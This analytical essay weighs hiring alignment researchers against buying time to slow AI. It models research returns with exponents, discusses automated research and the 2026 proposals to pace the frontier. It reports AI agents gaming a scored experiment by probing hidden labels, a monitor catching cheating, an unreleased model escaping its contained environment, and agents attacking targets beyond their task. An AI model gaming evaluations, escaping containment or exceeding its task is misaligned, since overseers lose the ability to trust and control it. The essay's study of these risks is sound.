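| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100s × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

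AutomatedCorp represents a company where AI systems have taken over the research. Its 200,000 agents think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The company has so few processors at a time because one calendar year's computing is spread over those 50 years.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with an even larger increase in staff, so he argues that it should speed up progress at least tenfold. His best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be hardly faster, has to explain why returns to time and staff fall off just above today's level.

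One possible explanation is that added researchers help less in a large company than in a small one. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the second increase in staff much larger than the first. Going from 800 to 4,000 people with a λ of 0.7 multiplies effective labour by 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 with a λ of 0.3 multiplies it by 3.2.

Speed counts for far more than numbers in this comparison. With a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making the original workers 50^0.4 = 4.8 times as fast, while having each worker think 50 times as fast counts as the full 50. The two changes together would multiply effective labour by about 240, but Greenblatt expects a speed-up of only 20 times. Much of the difference is presumably because computing power doesn't increase.

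Critics of the comparison objected that SlowCorp looks so weak because it has to use methods designed for different conditions. It has 625,000 processors per employee and can't finish an ordinary large training run in a week. A company that had always worked under these limits would have developed training methods that run in parallel and finish in a day, and software to choose and analyse most experiments. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less. AutomatedCorp would also have time to adapt to its circumstances, so the adapted SlowCorp is the fairer comparison. But few people have useful intuitions about such a company, which makes the argument much weaker.

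Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that someone has solved the problem of copies of an AI thinking alike. One reader pointed out that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. The reader thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one.

### The exponents in forecasts

The forecasts use widely different values of λ. The next table shows what several values imply for a company that multiplies its researchers by 50 and changes nothing else.

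| λ | Where it comes from | Equivalent increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 18.8 times |
| 0.7 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for a company growing to 4,000 | 15.5 times |
| 0.4 | a harsh penalty, from the discussion of their comparison | 4.8 times |
| 0.3 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for growth beyond 4,000 | 3.2 times |
| 0.2 | average of published economic estimates | 2.2 times |

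None of these values comes from watching an AI company's research staff grow while everything else stayed the same. The values 0.75 and 1 fit long-run growth data about equally well. Greenblatt and Lifland chose 0.7 and 0.3 to make their comparison cautious. The person who suggested 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty he had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering. The 0.4 figure is close to the 0.39 estimated from chess software.

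Most models also use one value of λ for every size of workforce. Trammell's ceiling argument and the *AIRA2* results are both reasons against this. The choice matters most for forecasts in which the number of AI researchers grows very fast, and less for those in which the agents mainly become faster or more capable, because λ applies only to the number of researchers.

### From measurable tasks to conceptual work

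All the experiments with agents used tasks that a program could score. Much alignment work can't be scored this way, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could make automated research misleading even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Some important tasks require judgment, such as deciding whether the evidence for a system's safety is good enough. If neither people nor agents can reliably check that judgment, the research can contain systematic mistakes that nobody notices, and developers may be wrongly confident that a system is aligned.

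Adding more AI agents as reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of missing an error, ten independent reviewers will all miss it about once in a thousand times. But if the ten are copies of one model and miss the same errors, they will all miss it half the time.

Agents have also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they worked out some of the hidden correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they didn't need the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Chen's monitoring system found attempted cheating in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 methods, and none of those attempts became a reported result. But that system checked the agents' work against a clear list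 of rules, and it is harder to judge whether a new theory of agency answers the right question.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and claims that agents speed up the use of existing knowledge but not exploration at the frontier. This conclusion comes from a theoretical framework, and it is hard to accept in full because AI models in 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. However, mathematicians could check those proofs. Agents may be able to take on more of alignment theory if researchers can turn more of it into precise problems, as UK AISI is trying to do. Someone would still have to judge whether each precise problem captures the original worry.

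Agents may also help conceptual work indirectly. Wen and his colleagues point out that each hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgment. If agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers have more time for those ideas. This is the benefit Grace described in 2013, and it doesn't require the agents to have conceptual insight.

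Some experiments will also take longer than 30 minutes. Chen's team expect that harder alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and they warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. In their main experiment, five agents made about 150 attempts on each failure, or about 30 per agent. If every attempt took three days and each agent had to learn from one attempt before starting the next, 30 attempts would take three months. More agents could try more methods at once, but each attempt would still take three days.

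## What this means for allocating money and people

Someone with money to spend on alignment can hire more researchers or try to buy time, which means funding work meant to delay dangerous AI so that safety research has longer. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that far more people should work on buying time, including 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers, up from about 20 percent. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment.

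### The case for buying time

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) argues that someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, while someone who spends a year on alignment research adds only one person's work. The extra year also goes to the best researchers, whom Larsen and colleagues thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They also thought more people could be good at buying time, since explaining a known problem clearly takes less unusual talent than inventing a new research agenda.

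Most of the work they had in mind was persuasion. Their follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, lists conversations with AI developers, demonstrations of alignment failures in existing models, meetings between rival companies, and tests that might convince a company to hold back a dangerous model. The number of teams that can usefully do this work at once is also limited. They guessed that one or two very good teams could organise all the useful meetings, while five or more could work on demonstrations.

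Linch, commenting on Akash's post, thought the numbers made buying time hard to justify. Perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, so a person would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching. Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the 30,000 make both options harder and so cancel out of the comparison. If 300 people do research, each contributes about 0.3 percent of it on average. Someone who buys time therefore matches an average researcher by saving 0.3 percent of a year for each year spent trying.

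Linch answered that the two options don't face the same resistance. Companies would gladly adopt an alignment method that cost them little, but a delay goes against what they want, and persuading 30,000 people takes more effort than persuading 300. Both sides were right, because the number of opponents doesn't change how much a day of delay is worth relative to a researcher, but it does affect how hard that delay is to get.

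### How long a delay matches one researcher

Emrik assumed perfect stacking. If progress depends on N^λ·T, as in the research equation, one more researcher raises it by a fraction of about λ/N, and a delay of d years raises it by d/T. The two are equal when

d = λT/N

McAleese counted 600 researchers in 2025. If five years are left, adding one researcher for all five years helps about as much as a delay of three days if λ is 1, or a day and a half if λ is 0.5.

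| λ | Delay worth one more researcher | Extra researchers worth a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 120 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 days | 264 |
| 0.39 (chess software) | 1.2 days | 358 |
| 0.2 (average of economic estimates) | 15 hours | 893 |

These figures compare only benefits. The choice between funding a hire and funding a delay also depends on what each costs and whether anyone can achieve it. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, or $1 million over the five years. At a λ of 1, a $1 million campaign would then have to delay dangerous AI by more than three days on average to be a better use of the money. Nobody has measured how much delay a campaign causes, and many campaigns probably cause none.

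Delaying AI by persuading individuals to quit can be hard. If the work of Linch's 30,000 people also stacks perfectly and would take five years, persuading one of them to quit delays AI by about an hour and a half. Fifty would have to quit to match one new alignment researcher, so on these assumptions, someone who leaves AI development to join alignment research does about fifty times as much good by joining as by leaving. This is why most serious proposals for delay involve rules that bind whole companies.

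The formula also holds only for small changes. If the share of those 600 people buying time rose from 20 to 50 percent, the number doing research would fall from 480 to 300. To make up for that, the 180 who switched would have to delay AI by three years if λ is 1, 16 months if it is 0.5, and about six months if it is 0.2. The proposal is therefore much easier to defend for someone who thinks that adding researchers brings sharply diminishing returns.

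### What the formula omits

A delay adds time at the end of the period, when the field is larger. If the field grows from 600 researchers to about 1,560 over five years, as McAleese's annual growth rate of 21 percent implies, one extra researcher throughout is worth a delay of only 1.2 days at a λ of 1, or 0.75 days at a λ of 0.5. These figures assume that the extra researcher doesn't add to the field's growth. If each recruit brought in others at the field's usual rate, the figures would be 2 days and 1.2 days.

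Recruits also take time to train. Using the earlier figures of two years' training and half of a mentor's time during it, a recruit adds a net two person-years over five years. This lowers the break-even from 3 days to 1.2 days.

Talent matters more than either of these. If ten of the 600 researchers are each worth 50 median ones, then at a λ of 1, adding a median researcher is worth 1.7 days of delay and adding one of the best is worth 84 days. A programme that can identify one such person among its applicants could do more good than most campaigns.

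Larsen and colleagues put the most value on "end time", meaning extra months just before someone would otherwise deploy AGI. By then researchers would know what kind of system they had to align and could have nearly as capable systems assist them. The three thought a year of research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years without them. If the last of the five years counts five times, a delay of 1.1 days at the end matches one researcher at a λ of 1. Slowing the whole field by publishing less is a less reliable way to gain end time, and a careful company that slows down early may have no lead left to use later.

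A delay also helps only if nobody else goes ahead. In 2022, Larsen and two co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less careful developers. If those companies stopped, they could delay AGI by no more than their lead, and a less careful company might then build it first. Larsen considered this the best argument against buying time. He and his co-authors accepted some of the risk because they thought having no alignment solution at all was the greater danger.

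Attempts to buy time can also backfire. Max Clarke, commenting on Akash's post, worried that clumsy outreach would turn AI developers against later, better attempts. If an attempt has a 60 percent chance of delaying AI by five days and a 40 percent chance of bringing it five days closer, it gains one day on average, which is less than a researcher is worth at a λ of 1. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch to buying time was probably a poor fit for that riskier work. Another commenter pointed out that alignment research can backfire too, because some of it has made AI more capable, and gave OpenAI as the main example.

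### Doing the work now or later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness: people working decades ahead can't see clearly what form a risk will take, so much of their work may turn out to be irrelevant. But he argued that several kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing a field's direction is easiest before people have committed to the old one. Better skills and new recruits keep contributing for years. And if a problem has serial depth, meaning that some steps can't begin until others are done, work has to start early enough to finish them all. He recommended spending more of the next decade on choosing directions, improving skills and growing the field, and leaving more of the direct research for later decades.

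That decade is now over, and his reasoning leads to different advice when less time remains. Suppose someone spends a year recruiting two researchers who need the training described above. If the recruits have five years, they add four person-years of research between them, compared with the one the recruiter gave up. If they have three, they add none, and the recruiter should have spent the year on research.

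If AI systems will do most alignment research shortly before the critical date, the value of human work today depends on how it combines with theirs. Human work now may seem hardly worth doing, which gives people a new reason to wait. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 post, attributes this conclusion to an additive model, in which human and AI work sum. If people do 600 units and AI systems do 10,000, 10 percent more human work raises the total by 0.6 percent. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' research, and their understanding determines how much of it they can use, so 10 percent more understanding raises the total by 10 percent.

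A commenter on the post agreed that supervision would limit the work but disagreed about what to do. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem later could prepare to supervise them by studying that problem now, or could work on general methods of overseeing AI. The commenter favoured general methods because they let people use more capable systems at the same risk and help with everyone's problems. The post's author replied that "the same risk" means little when nobody can measure the risk, and that measuring it would take the basic research the commenter wanted to put off.

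The same commenter suggested doing three kinds of work first. One is oversight, which people need before they can safely hand over research. Another is work that AI systems will speed up least, such as very conceptual research and policy. The last is problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI systems can work on quickly. UK AISI's attempt to break alignment theory into precise questions is an example of this last kind.

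Some evidence about how much people can leave to agents comes from a 2026 test described in Clark's *Import AI 467*, in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. It managed the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed its results as they would conference submissions and rejected both for poorly motivated experiments and a lack of new ideas. The agents had settled early on a narrow approach and struggled to abandon it. Two papers is a tiny sample, and newer models may already do better, but the failures were in choosing what to study, where the multiplicative model gives people the most influence.

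Relying on AI help doesn't remove the need for time either. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that automated alignment research helps a lot, but that developers still have to learn enough at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe before they build it.

### The 2026 proposals to slow development

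In 2022, buying time mostly meant persuading AI companies from outside. But in July 2026, about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, prints its text. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

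OpenAI slowed down first. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026).

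On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in July. Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with other governments.

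Amodei opposed an earlier pause, which the signatories of another open letter requested in 2023. They wanted at least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He still thinks that would have made little sense, because models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. This version of the argument for end time is persuasive for experiments but much less so for theory. The few people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, for example, hardly use models at all, and a long chain of conceptual steps begun in 2023 would be three years further along than one begun now.

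Other company leaders supported Amodei's proposed slowdown, but governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supported tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and insisted that China must not overtake the United States while American companies slowed down. That condition limits the delay to the length of the American lead, unless China also agrees to slow down.

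By the end of November, governments had taken some steps, including a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encouraged outside evaluation. Amodei (2026) welcomed both in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and set out five principles for a law. One was a waiting period, which he suggested should be 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

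Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and delayed pre-training its next model, the longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that, according to a METR finding that month, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If all the work remaining before a dangerous system is built sped up that much, five years of it would take about two and a half. Alignment researchers would then get about half as much done before the system arrived, unless AI sped up their work equally.

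### How much time the measures buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research. The table converts his median estimates, and the year or two that Amodei hoped for, into the number of extra researchers that would be worth as much as the delay. The calculation again uses 600 researchers and five years.

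| Measure | Delay | Researchers at λ = 1 | Researchers at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run six weeks later | 2–3 days | 1 | 1–2 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 5 | 9 |
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | 2 months | 20 | 41 |
| Amodei's hope | 1–2 years | 120–240 | 264–576 |

Lifland's estimates of the delays come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and he thinks it slightly underestimates the first delay. The two waiting periods would have to apply to every new AI model throughout the acceleration. They would also postpone the automation of nearly all office work by longer, about four weeks for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. A delay is worth more researchers if the deadline is closer. With two years left, a two-month delay is worth 50 researchers at a λ of 1 and about 100 at a λ of 0.5.

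A waiting period may help alignment more than its length suggests. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days, but its safety researchers can use the model immediately. That gives them a short head start with the best available assistant, which is the kind of time Larsen and colleagues valued most. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, covered evaluation as well as training, so it presumably kept some safety researchers from studying the models they most needed to understand.

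Critics thought this was far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon when the only safe thing is to stop. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If so, six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

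People disagree about how much delay is enough largely because they have different views of the research that remains. If the remaining work is mostly engineering on known problems, a year or two with the right staff could finish a lot of it. If it includes several of Soares's long conceptual steps, two years will rarely be enough, though they could still decide the outcome if the field would otherwise finish slightly too late.

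### What the added time was meant for

Amodei wrote that the question about a pause was always what anyone would do with the extra time. According to the summary in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his own answer was that companies would improve their operations, including monitoring, data management and the closed environments in which they run models. They would also work on alignment, interpretability, and tests that capable models can't evade.

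Most of what Anthropic has reported doing with its six weeks belongs to the first part. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it also trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work on alignment, safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

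This looks more like adding people than adding time. Thousands of separate security faults can be fixed almost entirely in parallel, so a company could fix them without delaying anything if it hired enough engineers. But the delay did free engineers who would otherwise have been training the next model. If 100 people worked on alignment for six weeks and then returned to their previous work, the field would gain as much as from a one-week delay at a λ of 1. If they stayed for five years, it would gain as much as from a ten-month delay. On these figures, where the staff work afterwards matters far more than the postponed run's effect on automated AI research, which is likely to be a delay of two or three days. However, much of their work is security and monitoring, which can contain a misaligned model for a while but doesn't show how to align it.

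Outsiders also need some way to check how companies use the time. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

Both companies have also proposed rules under which the length of a delay would depend on the research. Under Amodei's checkpoints, a model that reaches a certain capability could advance only once its developer had evidence of specific safety properties. OpenAI proposes something similar in its essay of 30 November, with the first threshold depending on whether people can still monitor the models. Such rules would give a company a commercial reason to hire alignment researchers, since they would shorten its wait, but also to accept weak evidence. Lifland's group opposes this kind of rule for now and prefers limits on the computing power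 companies may use for AI research.

### Theory, experiments and research leads

For conceptual theory, a funder should pay for longer grants before paying for more people. At the illustrative $200,000 per person per year, $10 million buys 50 person-years. Fifty people with one-year grants would spend much of that year learning the subject and applying for the next grant. Ten people with five-year grants, ideally starting from different ideas, could finish a sequence of steps that each take a year or more. This work is worth starting early because agents will probably speed it up least. But where somebody can turn the theory into precise questions with checkable answers, it may be worth paying more specialists for shorter periods, and paying for agents too.

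Experiments can use more people if computing power and access to models grow with the staff. If they don't, the money is better spent on computers, or on persuading companies to let outsiders study their models. Experiments that take heavy engineering and that nobody needs yet should wait, because agents are making research code cheaper to write every year and the work will probably cost less later. The experiments to pay for first are those that take a long time to run and those whose results will decide what others do next. At the roughly $4 per agent-hour that Chen's team paid, one researcher's annual cost would buy 50,000 agent-hours, not counting the computing needed for training. A funder might reasonably pay for both the agents and a person to check their work.

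Training research leads is worth most when the deadline is far away, because a good contributor may need several years to become a lead. A new lead who lets five waiting contributors start useful work adds six people. If all six work for the full five years, they are worth a delay of 18 days at a λ of 1, or nine days at 0.5. With ten years left, mentoring could be the best use of a grant, and a successful campaign for delay would make it better still. With three years left, the grant would probably be better spent on hiring experienced research managers from neighbouring fields who could start within months.
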